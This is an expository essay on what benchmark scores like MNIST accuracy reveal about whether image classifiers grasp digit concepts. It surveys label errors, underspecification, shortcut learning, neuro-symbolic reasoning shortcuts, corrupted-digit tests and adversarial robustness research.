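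Some of the official answers are also wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten well-known datasets for wrong labels. For MNIST, they used a convolutional network to flag the 100 test images whose labels looked least plausible, and showed each image to five paid workers. The workers could choose the official label, the network's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted an official label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers accepted it.

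Most workers agreed with the official label for 85 of the 100 images they checked. Of the other 15, most workers preferred the network's suggestion for ten and saw neither digit in three, and there was no majority for the remaining two. Those 15 are 0.15 percent of the 10,000 images, by far the lowest rate of the ten datasets, but there may be more wrong labels among the 9,900 images that nobody checked. Northcutt and colleagues also warn that the workers' corrections are sometimes mistaken, even when unanimous.

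The best classifiers now make fewer than 15 mistakes. Freiesleben and Zezulka give a figure of 13 for current methods, and An and colleagues' ensemble made nine. A reader who disagreed with all 15 disputed labels would score worse than either. The ensemble must have given the official answer on at least six of those 15, because it made only nine mistakes in total.

It may have done so for several reasons. Choosing the ensemble by its test score favoured combinations that happen to match odd labels. The training labels may contain the same kinds of errors, which a network can learn. Or the ensemble may be right about a few badly written digits that the workers misread.

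Northcutt and colleagues found some evidence that networks learn labelling mistakes. They ranked 34 models on only the mislabelled ImageNet images, first using the wrong labels and then using corrected ones. The model that agreed most often with the wrong labels fell from first to 29th, and the model that had been last rose to first. Part of this reversal is automatic, because a model that gives an image's original, wrong label can't also give the corrected one. Correcting the labels didn't change the models' ranking on the full ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets.

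Each MNIST test image counts for 0.01 percentage points, so error rates of 0.13 and 0.09 percent differ by four images. The exact 95 percent intervals for 13 and nine mistakes, roughly 0.07 to 0.22 percent and 0.04 to 0.17 percent, mostly overlap. At error rates this low, small differences mostly depend on whether a classifier gives the official answer for a few digits that people read differently or can't read at all.

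## How a classifier can pass without the concept

If a classifier gave the official answer on all 10,000 test images, we could be 95 percent confident that its error rate on fresh digits from the same source was below about 0.03 percent, but we still wouldn't know what rule it follows.

Suppose LeNet-5 were changed to answer "7" whenever the pixel in the top left corner is dark. That corner is blank throughout MNIST, so the altered program would give the same 10,000 answers as the original, including the same 82 mistakes. But it would call every digit in a photograph of a blackboard a 7, because the whole background is dark.

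For any two classifiers $f$ and $g$,

$$|R(f)-R(g)| \le P\big(f(X)\neq g(X)\big),$$

because their error rates can differ only through images that they label differently. If they agree on every image the source produces, they have the same error rate, and they can still disagree about everything else, which is nearly every possible image. A bigger test set from the same source doesn't help, since the two classifiers agree on those images too.

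The argument shows only that a high score doesn't guarantee that a classifier reads digits as people do. The score is still evidence, because it rules out every rule that would have scored badly, but it doesn't help in choosing between rules that would all have scored well. Nobody would end up with the corner rule by accident, so this matters in practice only if ordinary training produces rules of this kind, and several experiments show that it can.

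### Scores and assumptions

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the step from a score to a claim as

$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where $M$ is the measured score, $A$ the assumptions and $I$ the inference. Their framework comes from psychological testing, where the question of whether a score supports a claim about an ability goes by the name of construct validity. On the view they adopt, validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test itself. So it makes no sense to ask whether MNIST is a valid test until somebody says what they want to conclude from it.

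They ask researchers to state the claim precisely, list the assumptions it needs, look for evidence for and against each one, and then cut the claim back to what the evidence supports. Applied to the three things that "it knows what a 3 is" could mean, this gives:

| Claim about the classifier | Assumptions it needs besides a good score |
|---|---|
| It labels 3s correctly on images like those it was trained on | The test images had no influence on the classifier, are i.i.d. and are numerous enough |
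| It labels 3s correctly wherever a competent reader would | All of the above; the error rate stays about the same on other collections of digits; and those collections cover what readers count as a 3 |
| It has a representation of what makes something a 3, and uses it | Training would not have produced an equally good score without such a representation |

Grother's classifier made four times as many mistakes on digits written by students as on digits written by Census workers, which is direct evidence against the assumptions behind the claim about competent readers. Freiesleben and Zezulka similarly conclude that ImageNet scores are not error rates for image classification in general, partly because the scores drop sharply on slightly different images and partly because the collection is unbalanced. Dog breeds make up 120 of its 1,000 classes, and about a fifth of the images could reasonably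 have more than one label. They also find the task of image classification vague, unless it is defined by listing the collections people test on. "Every 3 a competent reader could read" is vague in the same way.

The assumption about representation is an addition to their framework, whose conditions all concern how well a model performs. It is also the hardest to support, because anyone who relies on it has to exclude rules that nobody has thought of.

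### Fifty networks with one score

People who build classifiers usually keep only one, so they rarely see how many different classifiers could have reached the same score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same convolutional network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They then tested all 50 networks on the ordinary test photographs, on artificially damaged versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

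| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Coarse pixels | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

Average accuracy fell, as expected, because the networks had not trained on damaged photographs. The spread in accuracy between networks was also over 20 times as large on coarse pixels as on ordinary images. With 50,000 test images, luck would account for only about 0.2 points, too little to explain that spread. Accuracy on the ordinary test set was at most weakly related to accuracy on the damaged images, so no one could have picked out the better networks in advance.

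D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many classifiers that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. The classifier the builders get then depends on choices that seem unimportant, such as the random seed. A typical pair of their 50 networks disagreed on the labels of 16 percent of the ordinary test images and 51 percent of the ObjectNet images.

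A much larger network, first trained on 300 million other images and close to the best available in 2020, was more accurate on all of these tests. But its copies still varied by 1.9 points on images with changed contrast, against 0.1 on ordinary ones. So the builders can't use the ordinary test score to tell which copies handle changed contrast well, because copies that handle it badly score almost the same.

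### One pixel, ten templates and shuffled pictures

Some rules that do well on MNIST are simple enough to inspect completely. The simplest use a single pixel. *Distinguishing pairs of classes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with just one pixel*, a programmer's web page, takes each of the 45 pairs of digits and looks for the one pixel whose darkness best separates them in the training images. *Distinguishing pairs of classes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with just one pixel* then reports how well that pixel does on held-out images:

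| Result on held-out images | Digit pairs |
|---|---|
| 99% accuracy, the best | 0 and 1 |
| At least 95% | 3 of 45, namely 0 and 1, 0 and 4, 1 and 8 |
| At least 90% | 15 of 45 |
| 76%, the worst | 3 and 5 |

The pixel that distinguishes a 0 from a 1 is probably near the middle of the image. MNIST centres every digit, so a 1 nearly always has ink there and a 0 has its hole. A program could therefore tell 0s from 1s with 99 percent accuracy by checking only that pixel, with no information about roundness or straightness.

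Guessing is already right half the time on such pairs, however, and no single pixel can sort images into ten classes. The same exercise on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, found 33 pairs of classes that one pixel separates with at least 90 percent accuracy. Yet Fashion-MNIST is the harder of the two sets for ordinary classifiers choosing among all ten classes, so easily separated pairs don't show that the full task is easy.

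The linear classifier uses all the pixels, but crudely. Its 784 weights for "3", laid out as a picture, form a template with high values where ink counts towards a 3 and low values where it counts against. The classifier in effect places the image over each of its ten templates and adds up the weights under the ink. It does not look for strokes, corners or loops, and a 3 shifted a few pixels to the side lands on different weights. This method classifies 88 percent of the test images correctly. LeCun and colleagues also tried 45 templates, one for each pair of digits, and combined their outputs into a score for each digit, which raised the accuracy to 92.4 percent.

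For many pairs of digits, a template can separate the two perfectly. Hajnal repeated the separation tests on the training and test images combined and got the same answer for every pair. Thus one weighted sum separates all 7,141 of MNIST's 3s from all 7,293 of its 7s. Hajnal's program used the test labels for this, so training on the usual 60,000 images might not find that sum. But no digit can be separated in this way from the other nine together, even on the training set alone. An accuracy of 99 percent on all ten digits is therefore good evidence that a classifier is doing more than comparing images with ten templates.

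The support vector machine is a harder case because its score is so much better, at 98.6 percent. LeCun and colleagues note that, like a fully connected network, it would do just as well if someone shuffled the pixels of every image by one fixed rule. The reason is that it uses an image only through its products with stored training images,

$$x \cdot z = \sum_{i=1}^{784} x_i z_i .$$

Shuffling both images in the same way reorders the 784 products but doesn't change their sum, so every later step of the calculation is unchanged too. A machine trained on shuffled digits would give exactly the same answers as one trained on ordinary digits. The machine's accuracy therefore can't depend on the strokes of a 3 being connected, since shuffling disconnects them.

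The support vector machine can learn that two particular pixels are often dark together in a 3, so it does not treat each pixel separately. But it has no information about which pixels are neighbours, so what it learns about one part of the image does not carry over to the part next to it. Most people would say that a 3 is a certain kind of line, but the machine recognises 3s very well without being given any information about what a line is.

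### Colour instead of shape

A template at least responds to where the ink is, but in a well-known experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a network came to rely mainly on something unrelated to the digit. The experimenters divided the MNIST digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, then changed the images and labels in two steps.

1. They switched the label of a random quarter of the images, so that a perfect reader of digits would agree with the label only 75 percent of the time.
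2. They coloured each digit red or green to match its label, with some exceptions. The colour disagreed with the label in 20 percent of the images in one training set, 10 percent in another, and 90 percent in the test set.

Colour was therefore a better guide to the label than shape in both training sets, and a very bad one in the test set. The last two rows of this table follow from the set-up by calculation, with the two training sets counted equally:

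| Classifier | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Network with ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Same training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Rule that uses only colour | 85% | 10% |
| Rule that uses only shape | 75% | 75% |

The network did far worse on the test set than guessing, which would score 50 percent. It did not follow colour alone, which would have scored 10 percent. Its 87.4 percent on the training set must include some images it had memorised, because no rule can beat 85 percent on new images from the training sources.

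Combining colour with shape does not raise that limit. In the training images, colour and shape indicate different labels about a third of the time, and colour is right in roughly 65 percent of those cases. The best policy is therefore to follow colour whenever the two conflict, which is the same as ignoring shape.

Training worked properly in this experiment, since it found nearly the best rule for the data it had. A validation set from the same sources would not have helped, because the colour rule scores 85 percent on it and the shape rule 75. Even a careful builder following the usual procedure would have kept the classifier that goes mostly by colour and rejected the one that reads digits.

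*Invariant Risk Minimization* proposes fixing this with a training method that penalises rules whose reliability changes between the two training sets. Colour predicts the label correctly 80 percent of the time in one set and 90 percent in the other, while shape does so 75 percent of the time in both. A classifier trained this way scored 66.9 percent on the test set. The method works only if the builders know which set each image came from and the shortcut's reliability happens to differ between the sets.

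The experimenters deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, which made colour a better predictor of the label than shape. With correct labels, a classifier that read shape would be right every time and would beat any colour rule. The experiment shows what happens when the easy cue is also the better one, but not what networks do when shape is at least as good.

### Easy cues come first

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, tracked a network as it trained on coloured digits. The network learned colour very quickly, and shape became the dominant influence only later. Adding random noise to the images made the network rely more on colour, although the noise was unrelated to the labels. Presumably the noise obscured thin strokes more than a colour that covers the whole digit. Smaller batches reduced the reliance on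 colour.

The slopes used in gradient descent may explain why an early start matters. With two labels and an untrained network, the slope for the score of an image's correct label is about −0.5. Once colour alone has raised that label's probability to 0.95, the slope is −0.05, so the image changes the weights only a tenth as much, including any weights that might have come to detect shape. Images with the "wrong" colour still have steep slopes, but there may be few of them or none.

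Shah and colleagues proposed a more general hypothesis in 2020, called simplicity bias, that networks tend to rely on the simplest cue that works, even when others would work too. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found some support for it in an experiment with digits as the shortcut. They took small photographs in ten classes and stamped an MNIST digit in the upper left corner of each. The digit matched the class in at least 15 out of 16 images, so a network could do well by reading the digit and ignoring the photograph.

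To find out where in a network the damage occurs, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained pairs of networks that shared some layers. One network in each pair received photographs stamped with matching digits, and the other received photographs stamped with random digits. No single group of layers was responsible. The early layers contributed mostly by picking up the digit, and the later ones by losing the features of the photographed object. That loss would be expected if a network stops using harder cues once an easy one is available, but Tsoy and Konstantinov point out that too much regularisation could also play a part.

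The tendency to learn simple rules seems to help large networks generalise, but it also favours a shortcut whenever the shortcut is simpler than the rule that defines the class. Whether this tendency helps or harms depends on which simple rules fit the training images.

Researchers don't fully agree on what counts as a shortcut. Li and colleagues list three definitions in use: a feature that works on data from the training source but fails when the source changes, a feature whose link with the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny deliberate changes to the image can disrupt. They also propose a formal definition and use it to prove that any classifier with less than perfect accuracy has a shortcut. That seems too broad, because a network can misread one badly smudged 8 without relying on a shortcut.

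### Right sums from wrong digits

A system can even get every answer right while misreading every digit. The standard example is a task called MNIST-Addition. The system receives two digit images and has to give their sum, and the training labels contain only sums. A network turns each image into ten probabilities, one per digit, and a fixed program does the adding. The probability of the sum $y$ is

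$$P(y) = \sum_{a+b=y} p_a(\text{first image})\; p_b(\text{second image}),$$

and the loss is $-\ln P(y)$ for the correct sum. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, point out that nine different pairs of digits add up to 10. The loss depends only on their total probability and is the same whichever of the nine pairs the network favours.

Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, built a case in which this causes trouble. The even digits appear only in the sums 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8. If $r_d$ is the number that the network reads when it receives the digit $d$, all labels are correct as long as

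$$r_0+r_6=6,\quad r_4+r_6=10,\quad r_2+r_8=10,\quad r_4+r_8=12 .$$

These are four equations with five unknowns. Choosing a value for $r_4$ settles the rest, and six choices keep every reading between 0 and 9:

| 0 read as | 2 read as | 4 read as | 6 read as | 8 read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
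| 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

All six would score 100 percent on a test set with the same four sums. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on these sums together with all the sums of two odd digits, and the networks often learned the solution in the last row. The researchers think this happened because 4 and 9 look alike. When networks learned the even and the odd sums one after the other, without digit labels, they got only about 10 percent of new combinations right.

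The failure depends on which sums the training set contains. Adding 4 + 4 = 8 to it would force the network to read 4 as 4, and the other readings would follow. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) shows more generally that if the training set contains every pair of digits, the doubles alone determine how the network must read all ten digits. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) uses the full task as a shortcut-free reference for this reason. The prediction held in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026), where ten networks trained without digit labels read both digits correctly in 96.77 percent of held-out pairs. In all the other pairs the sum was wrong too, so none of the networks had found a shortcut.

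A set of sums can determine how a classifier reads some digits but not others. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) uses only the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. These sums fix the readings of 0 and 1, but they allow three ways to read 2, 3 and 4, two of which are wrong.

The proof for the full task also assumes that the network processes each image separately. If it receives both at once, it can give the right sum without identifying either digit. Marconato and colleagues note that if the training sums are all 2 or 3, the network could always give 2 as the first digit, and then 0 or 1 as the second depending on the pair as a whole.

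For some tasks, no amount of data is enough to teach a classifier which digit is which. Galván-López and colleagues trained systems to judge whether a 4 by 4 sudoku filled with handwritten digits follows the rules. A valid board stays valid if all the 1s are swapped with all the 2s, and all 24 ways of naming the four digits fit every board. One method with no digit labels judged about 76 percent of the boards correctly but read only 32 percent of the digits correctly, not much better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Two methods that also received one labelled image of each digit read almost 99 percent of the digits correctly.

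An ordinary digit classifier can't swap names in this way, because its labels name the digits directly. The sums matter for the claim about representation because a builder who saw the adding system get every sum right would naturally take its internal "9" to stand for a 9, when it also responds to 4s. The network can still tell the even digits apart by their shapes, but it has the wrong number for each shape, and the scores on the training sums don't show this.

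### Ink marks and an unfamiliar camera

Shortcuts also turn up in systems built for practical use. D'Amour and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues in which a network that identified skin cancer from photographs relied heavily on the ink that surgeons draw around a suspicious spot. The ink was a good sign of cancer in the training photographs because a doctor had already examined the patient and found reason to worry.

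This case has the same structure as the coloured digits. The doctor may have known things that the photograph does not show, such as how the spot felt, so a network that ignored the ink would have scored worse. But the system is meant to help with the diagnosis, so it has to work on photographs taken before anyone has drawn on the skin.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested a network that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They made ten versions that differed only in the random starting weights of the last stage of training. The versions did about equally well on photographs from the four types of camera in the training set, but their performance varied more on photographs from a fifth type. The test on the fifth type used only 287 photographs, against 3,712 in the ordinary test set, but a statistical check suggested that the smaller number did not explain the extra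 variation. Two of the versions gave probabilities that were equally trustworthy for the familiar cameras but clearly differed in trustworthiness for the new one.

The two cases call for different remedies. For the skin network, the builders needed photographs without ink. More photographs with ink would not have helped, because the ink did predict the label in that source. For the eye disease network, a good version may already have been among the ten, and the builders needed photographs from the fifth camera to find it.

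### When a shortcut is good enough

A bank may care only about the error rate on its own cheques. If every image the bank produces has a blank margin, even the classifier with the corner rule will do no harm. On this view, a shortcut that holds wherever the system is used is a good rule for the job.

That is right if the claim is only that the system is useful, and if the cue keeps predicting the label for as long as the bank uses the system. Templates and shuffled-pixel methods are acceptable there. The bank has fixed forms and its own scanners, and its clerks can check a fresh sample of cheques every month. Knowing whether the classifier has the concept of a 3 would not change any of the bank's decisions.

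Even then, a low error rate may not be what the bank needs. Freiesleben and Zezulka require the score to reflect what right and wrong answers are worth in the application, and the test to resemble the application. Their example is weather models that score well on average by producing smooth, blurry forecasts, although the people who use forecasts care a great deal about storms. With cheques, it matters whether the system can pass doubtful digits to a clerk, so a bank would pay more for a network that is better at picking out the digits it is likely to get wrong. LeCun and colleagues found that versions of an earlier network, LeNet-4, differed in this ability even though their error rates were identical.

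The defence fails when using the system breaks the link between the cue and the label, as with the surgeons' ink. It also fails when somebody has a reason to interfere. A forger who discovered the corner rule might be able to make the classifier read a 1 as a 7 by adding a dot of ink that no clerk would notice. It can fail without interference too, if the bank buys new scanners that leave a dark edge around each image. The bank would have reason to check the scanners first if it knew that its classifier depends on blank margins, but it can't learn that from the test score alone.

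The defence also can't support the claim that a classifier reads 3s wherever a competent reader would, since that claim covers 3s on blackboards and brass door numbers. Someone who thinks having a concept is just having an ability might reply that a rule that agreed with competent readers on all of those 3s would not be a shortcut, however strangely it worked. That seems fair, at least for the part of the concept that consists in recognising 3s. But the rule would have to work for every 3 that people can read, which is a much stronger condition than working for every 3 that one bank receives.

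## Checking whether a classifier has the concept

To test whether a classifier can read digits beyond those from its training source, researchers give it digits from another source or alter the ones they have. The new images should be easy for people to read, so that a mistake counts against the classifier, and should differ from the training images in a way people can describe.

### Damaged digits

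In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) altered the MNIST test images in 15 ways, chosen from a list of 31. They blurred, rotated and shifted the digits, covered them with fog or splotches, and drew zigzags across them. They set the strength of each change so that convolutional networks did worse while the digits stayed readable.

An ordinary convolutional network got 99.2 percent of the unchanged digits right and 90.7 percent of the changed ones, so its error rate rose about twelvefold. Mu and Gilmer then trained the network further, either on the other 30 kinds of change or on the very change they were testing:

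| Change to the test digits | Ordinary training | Plus the 30 other changes | Plus this change only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Dotted line drawn across | 98.1% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Rotated | 93.7% | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Colours inverted in a central stripe | 91.5% | 75.4% | 99.3% |
| Only the outlines left | 67.2% | 74.0% | 99.1% |
| Shifted | 56.3% | 87.4% | 99.1% |
| Average of all 15 changes | 90.7% | 92.2% | 99.1% |

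The failure on shifted digits is surprising, because the shared filters detect a stroke end anywhere in the image. But the fully connected layers that follow have separate weights for each position, and because the training digits were centred, those weights were probably never trained on a 3 near the edge.

The network can learn to handle any single change to the images almost perfectly, but training on 30 changes helps little with another one and sometimes makes it do worse. It seems to learn fog and stripes separately, without learning that a 3 is still a 3 when the image is degraded. People can read a foggy 3 without practising on foggy digits, although they have seen plenty of other things through fog.

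These figures count against the claim that a classifier reads 3s wherever a competent reader would, but it is harder to say how strongly. Mu and Gilmer tuned the changes to lower the accuracy of convolutional networks, so 90.7 percent is not an estimate of accuracy on bad images from any natural source. They also judged readability by looking at the images and did not measure people's accuracy, though they report that a person could easily read most of the images the network got wrong.

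*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that training with added random noise makes a network significantly better on MNIST-C. *uTHCD-C* (2026) applies the same design to handwritten Tamil characters, with ten kinds of damage, including one that thins the pen strokes, at five strengths.

### Inverted colours

A simpler change is to swap light and dark. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, trained LeNet-5 on ordinary digits and tested it on inverted ones. Its accuracy fell from 99.21 to 34.65 percent, and it answered "4" and "6" far too often. When they added shifted and mirrored copies to the training set, accuracy on ordinary digits hardly changed, but on inverted digits it fell to 12.38 percent, close to guessing. (Mirrored copies are an odd choice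 for digits, since a mirrored 3 is no longer a proper 3.)

Hosseini and colleagues also asked ten people to classify traffic signs. Inverting the colours lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point, while a network's accuracy fell from 98.54 to 12.66 percent. The researchers did not test people on inverted digits, but people read light digits on dark blackboards.

A later experiment suggests they went too far in taking the result as a sign that training does not teach networks the concepts. *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* (2021) adds two sets of fixed filters to a network, one responding to light spots on a dark background and the other to dark spots on a light one. After training on ordinary digits alone, this network scored 93.9 percent on inverted digits, compared with 29.0 percent for the same network without the filters.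 A dark digit produces much the same pattern in one set of filters as a light digit does in the other, so the later layers receive patterns similar to those they were trained on.

So the failure on inverted digits may come entirely from the first steps of processing. It shows that an ordinary network can't read every 3 that a competent reader can, but it is very weak evidence about whether the network represents the shape of a 3. The designers deserve the credit for the repair, because they knew that swapping light and dark doesn't change a digit.

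Designers can also supply such knowledge through the training images. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), networks read digits on coloured backgrounds with over 99 percent accuracy after training with a built-in model of how background colours vary. With a change of contrast, the same approach raised accuracy only from just over 30 percent to nearly 60 percent.

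### Digits from another collection

Artificially altered images keep the original handwriting. A separate collection of digits changes the writers, pens, paper and scanners all at once, and nobody chose its images to be hard for networks.

*Barnamala* (2026) tests this on digits in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali. Two networks did equally well on new images from their own source. On an independently made collection, one got 62.7 percent right and the other, a "distilled" network trained to imitate another network, got 76.6 percent. The researchers had inverted the collection's images to match the training set and checked for near-duplicates, so neither an inversion mismatch nor near-duplicates explain the results.

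They then froze the distilled network's earlier layers and trained only a new last layer on the other collection, which raised accuracy to 85.4 percent. Gently retraining the whole network raised it to 97.8 percent. The earlier layers therefore already contained much of the information needed for the unfamiliar digits, but the original last layer used it poorly.

Part of the difficulty can come from how the digits are framed. *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* (2015) compares MNIST with digits from the US postal service and finds that MNIST's digits mostly stay near the centre of the image, while the postal ones fill more of it. A person would hardly notice the difference, but it may greatly affect a network that does poorly on shifted digits.

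Of the checks that use changed or unfamiliar images, testing the classifier on a second collection gives the fairest evidence of whether it can recognize as wide a range of 3s as people can. But this test covers only the collections that somebody has made.

### Images that are not digits

A classifier that labels every real 3 correctly might also label a picture of static as a 3. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used a program to search for images that a digit network would label with high confidence. The network was a version of LeNet with an error rate of 0.94 percent. For every digit, the search soon found images that the network labelled with 99.99 percent confidence but that no person would recognise as a digit. Some looked like static. Others had regular patterns, with vertical bars in many of the supposed 1s and a horizontal bar near the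 bottom of many of the supposed 2s.

The softmax formula makes this kind of confidence cheap. Dividing its top and bottom by $e^{s_3}$ gives

$$p_3 = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq 3} e^{\,s_j-s_3}},$$

so the probability of "3" depends only on how far its score lies above the other nine. A lead of 11.4 over each of them is enough for 99.99 percent, whether the scores themselves are high or low. The ten probabilities must add up to 1, and no set of scores can mean "none of these". The nearest thing would be ten equal probabilities, but training never rewarded that, because every training image was a digit with one correct label.

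To be classified as a 3, an image therefore needs only the features that separate a 3 from the other nine digits, and it can lack nearly all of a 3's other features.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix this by adding an eleventh label for non-digits, using the images that had fooled the network as examples of the new class. The retrained network rejected those images, but a new search found others that fooled it, and this continued through many rounds of retraining. Some of the images also fooled a second network with different starting weights or a different design, so the weakness isn't specific to one network.

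The comparison with people is a little unfair, since people can decline to answer but the network had to pick a digit. A person forced to choose would also pick one, so the striking part is the network's confidence. The images also came from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often a network would receive such images in use. Software that cuts up strings of handwriting does, however, produce fragments that are not digits.

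None of the three claims about knowing what a 3 is quite covers this failure, because they concern what the classifier does with 3s. If having a concept means being able to tell its instances from everything else, the failure matters a good deal, because the network with 0.94 percent error lacks part of that ability.

### Small deliberate changes

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that a change too small for people to notice can make a network mislabel an image it had classified correctly. Many proposed defences turned out not to work. The one that held up best for digits comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who changed what training tries to achieve. Ordinary training makes the average loss small. Theirs makes the average worst-case loss small:

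$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and $S$ is the set of changes the network should withstand. For MNIST, each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. At every training step, a program looks for the change in $S$ that raises the loss most, then trains the network on the altered image. The best network was more than 89 percent accurate under the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the same method reached 46 percent.

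It would be natural to conclude that the network now recognises digits by their shape. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, argue that it does not. They measured the smallest change that made each of several classifiers give a wrong label, in three different ways. The table gives the median over the test images, and higher is better:

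| Measure of the change | Ordinary network | Ordinary, pixels rounded to black or white | Mądry and colleagues | Schott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Overall size (root of the summed squares) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Number of pixels changed | 9 | 11 | 4 | 22 |

The network of Mądry and colleagues is strong on the measure it was trained for, but barely better than an ordinary network when changes are measured by overall size. Changing four pixels is typically enough to fool it, compared with nine for the ordinary network. An ordinary network can also get much of the same strength without special training. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so rounding them removes most small changes, and an ordinary network that does this matches the specially trained network's median of 0.34. At a limit of 0.3, the specially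 trained network is still clearly better, with 88 percent accuracy against 64. Schott and colleagues also object that it confidently labels unrecognisable images and that the changes that fool it make little sense to people.

Their own classifier works by comparing the image with what each digit would look like. It has ten drawing programs, one per digit, and each turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a picture $G_k(z)$. Given a new image $x$, it searches for the settings with which each program comes closest:

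$$\ell_k(x) = \max_z \left[-\frac{\lVert G_k(z)-x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} - D(z)\right],$$

where $D(z)$ is a penalty for unusual settings and $\sigma$ fixes how much a mismatch counts. The digit whose program gives the best match becomes the label. To allow for images that match nothing, Schott and colleagues change the softmax to

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_k}+\eta}{\sum_j \left(e^{\alpha \ell_j}+\eta\right)},$$

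where $\alpha$ is a scaling factor and $\eta$ a small positive number. If all ten matches are very poor, the exponentials are tiny beside $\eta$ and every digit gets a probability of about one tenth. The change didn't help ordinary networks with unrecognisable images, so the drawing programs matter as well as the formula.

This classifier got 99.0 percent of ordinary test digits right. The altered images that fooled it often looked to people like something between two digits, and it did not label unrecognisable images confidently. Its design also makes its decisions unusually easy to understand, because it decides whether an image is a 3 by how well a drawing of a 3 fits. These results and the design make it one of the better candidates for having a representation of what makes something a 3 and using it.

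It has drawbacks. To classify an image, it has to search through thousands of candidate settings for every digit, and a preliminary version scored only 54 percent on CIFAR-10. Schott and colleagues also admit that the design blocks some standard attacks, which may make it look more robust than it is. Any attack gives only an upper limit on how much change a classifier can withstand.

Mu and Gilmer later tested both methods on their damaged digits. A network trained in the way Mądry and colleagues propose averaged 78.8 percent, the drawing-based classifier of Schott and colleagues 81.4 percent, and the ordinary network 90.7 percent. The drawing-based classifier did better than the ordinary network on digits with zigzags or dotted lines across them, but it got only 24 percent right when the digits had a stripe of inverted colour. Presumably none of its ten programs can draw a digit with a stripe,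 so all ten fit badly. A good result on tiny deliberate changes does not predict a good result on fog, or vice versa.

### Robust to changes that matter

A classifier can also be too stable. If someone alters an image of a 3 until people read it as a 5, the label should change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made such images from MNIST digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. In one, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but robust networks still classify it as a 3.

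Forty people viewed the altered digits, mixed with ordinary ones. Of 100 digits with a limited number of changed pixels, 55 looked like a different digit to at least 70 percent of the people. On images that people read as a different digit, an ordinary network gave the same answer as people 80 percent of the time. The classifier of Schott and colleagues did so 58 percent of the time, and the other robust models between 27 and 56 percent.

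One network came with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87 percent of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct label. The proof is valid, but it guarantees the same label even when the changes turn the image into a different digit. When one of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, people read most of them as different digits, and the network agreed with people on only 12 percent.

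Counting or adding up pixel changes is a poor measure of how different two digits look. Moving a 3 slightly changes many pixels but leaves it a 3, while closing its two gaps changes few pixels and makes it an 8. Any limit on the size of a change, measured this way, will therefore exclude some harmless changes or allow some that turn one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure without this problem would require solving the recognition problem itself. If the measure always placed images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits, a nearest-neighbour classifier using it would never make a mistake.

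A network this rigid can score 99 percent on the ordinary test because MNIST digits are so tidy that hardly any lie near the border between two classes. MNIST also contains cues that are reliable within it but irrelevant in general. For example, the number of dark pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and small changes to the image don't disturb it. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data made the robust networks agree with people more often, but those trained to withstand large changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

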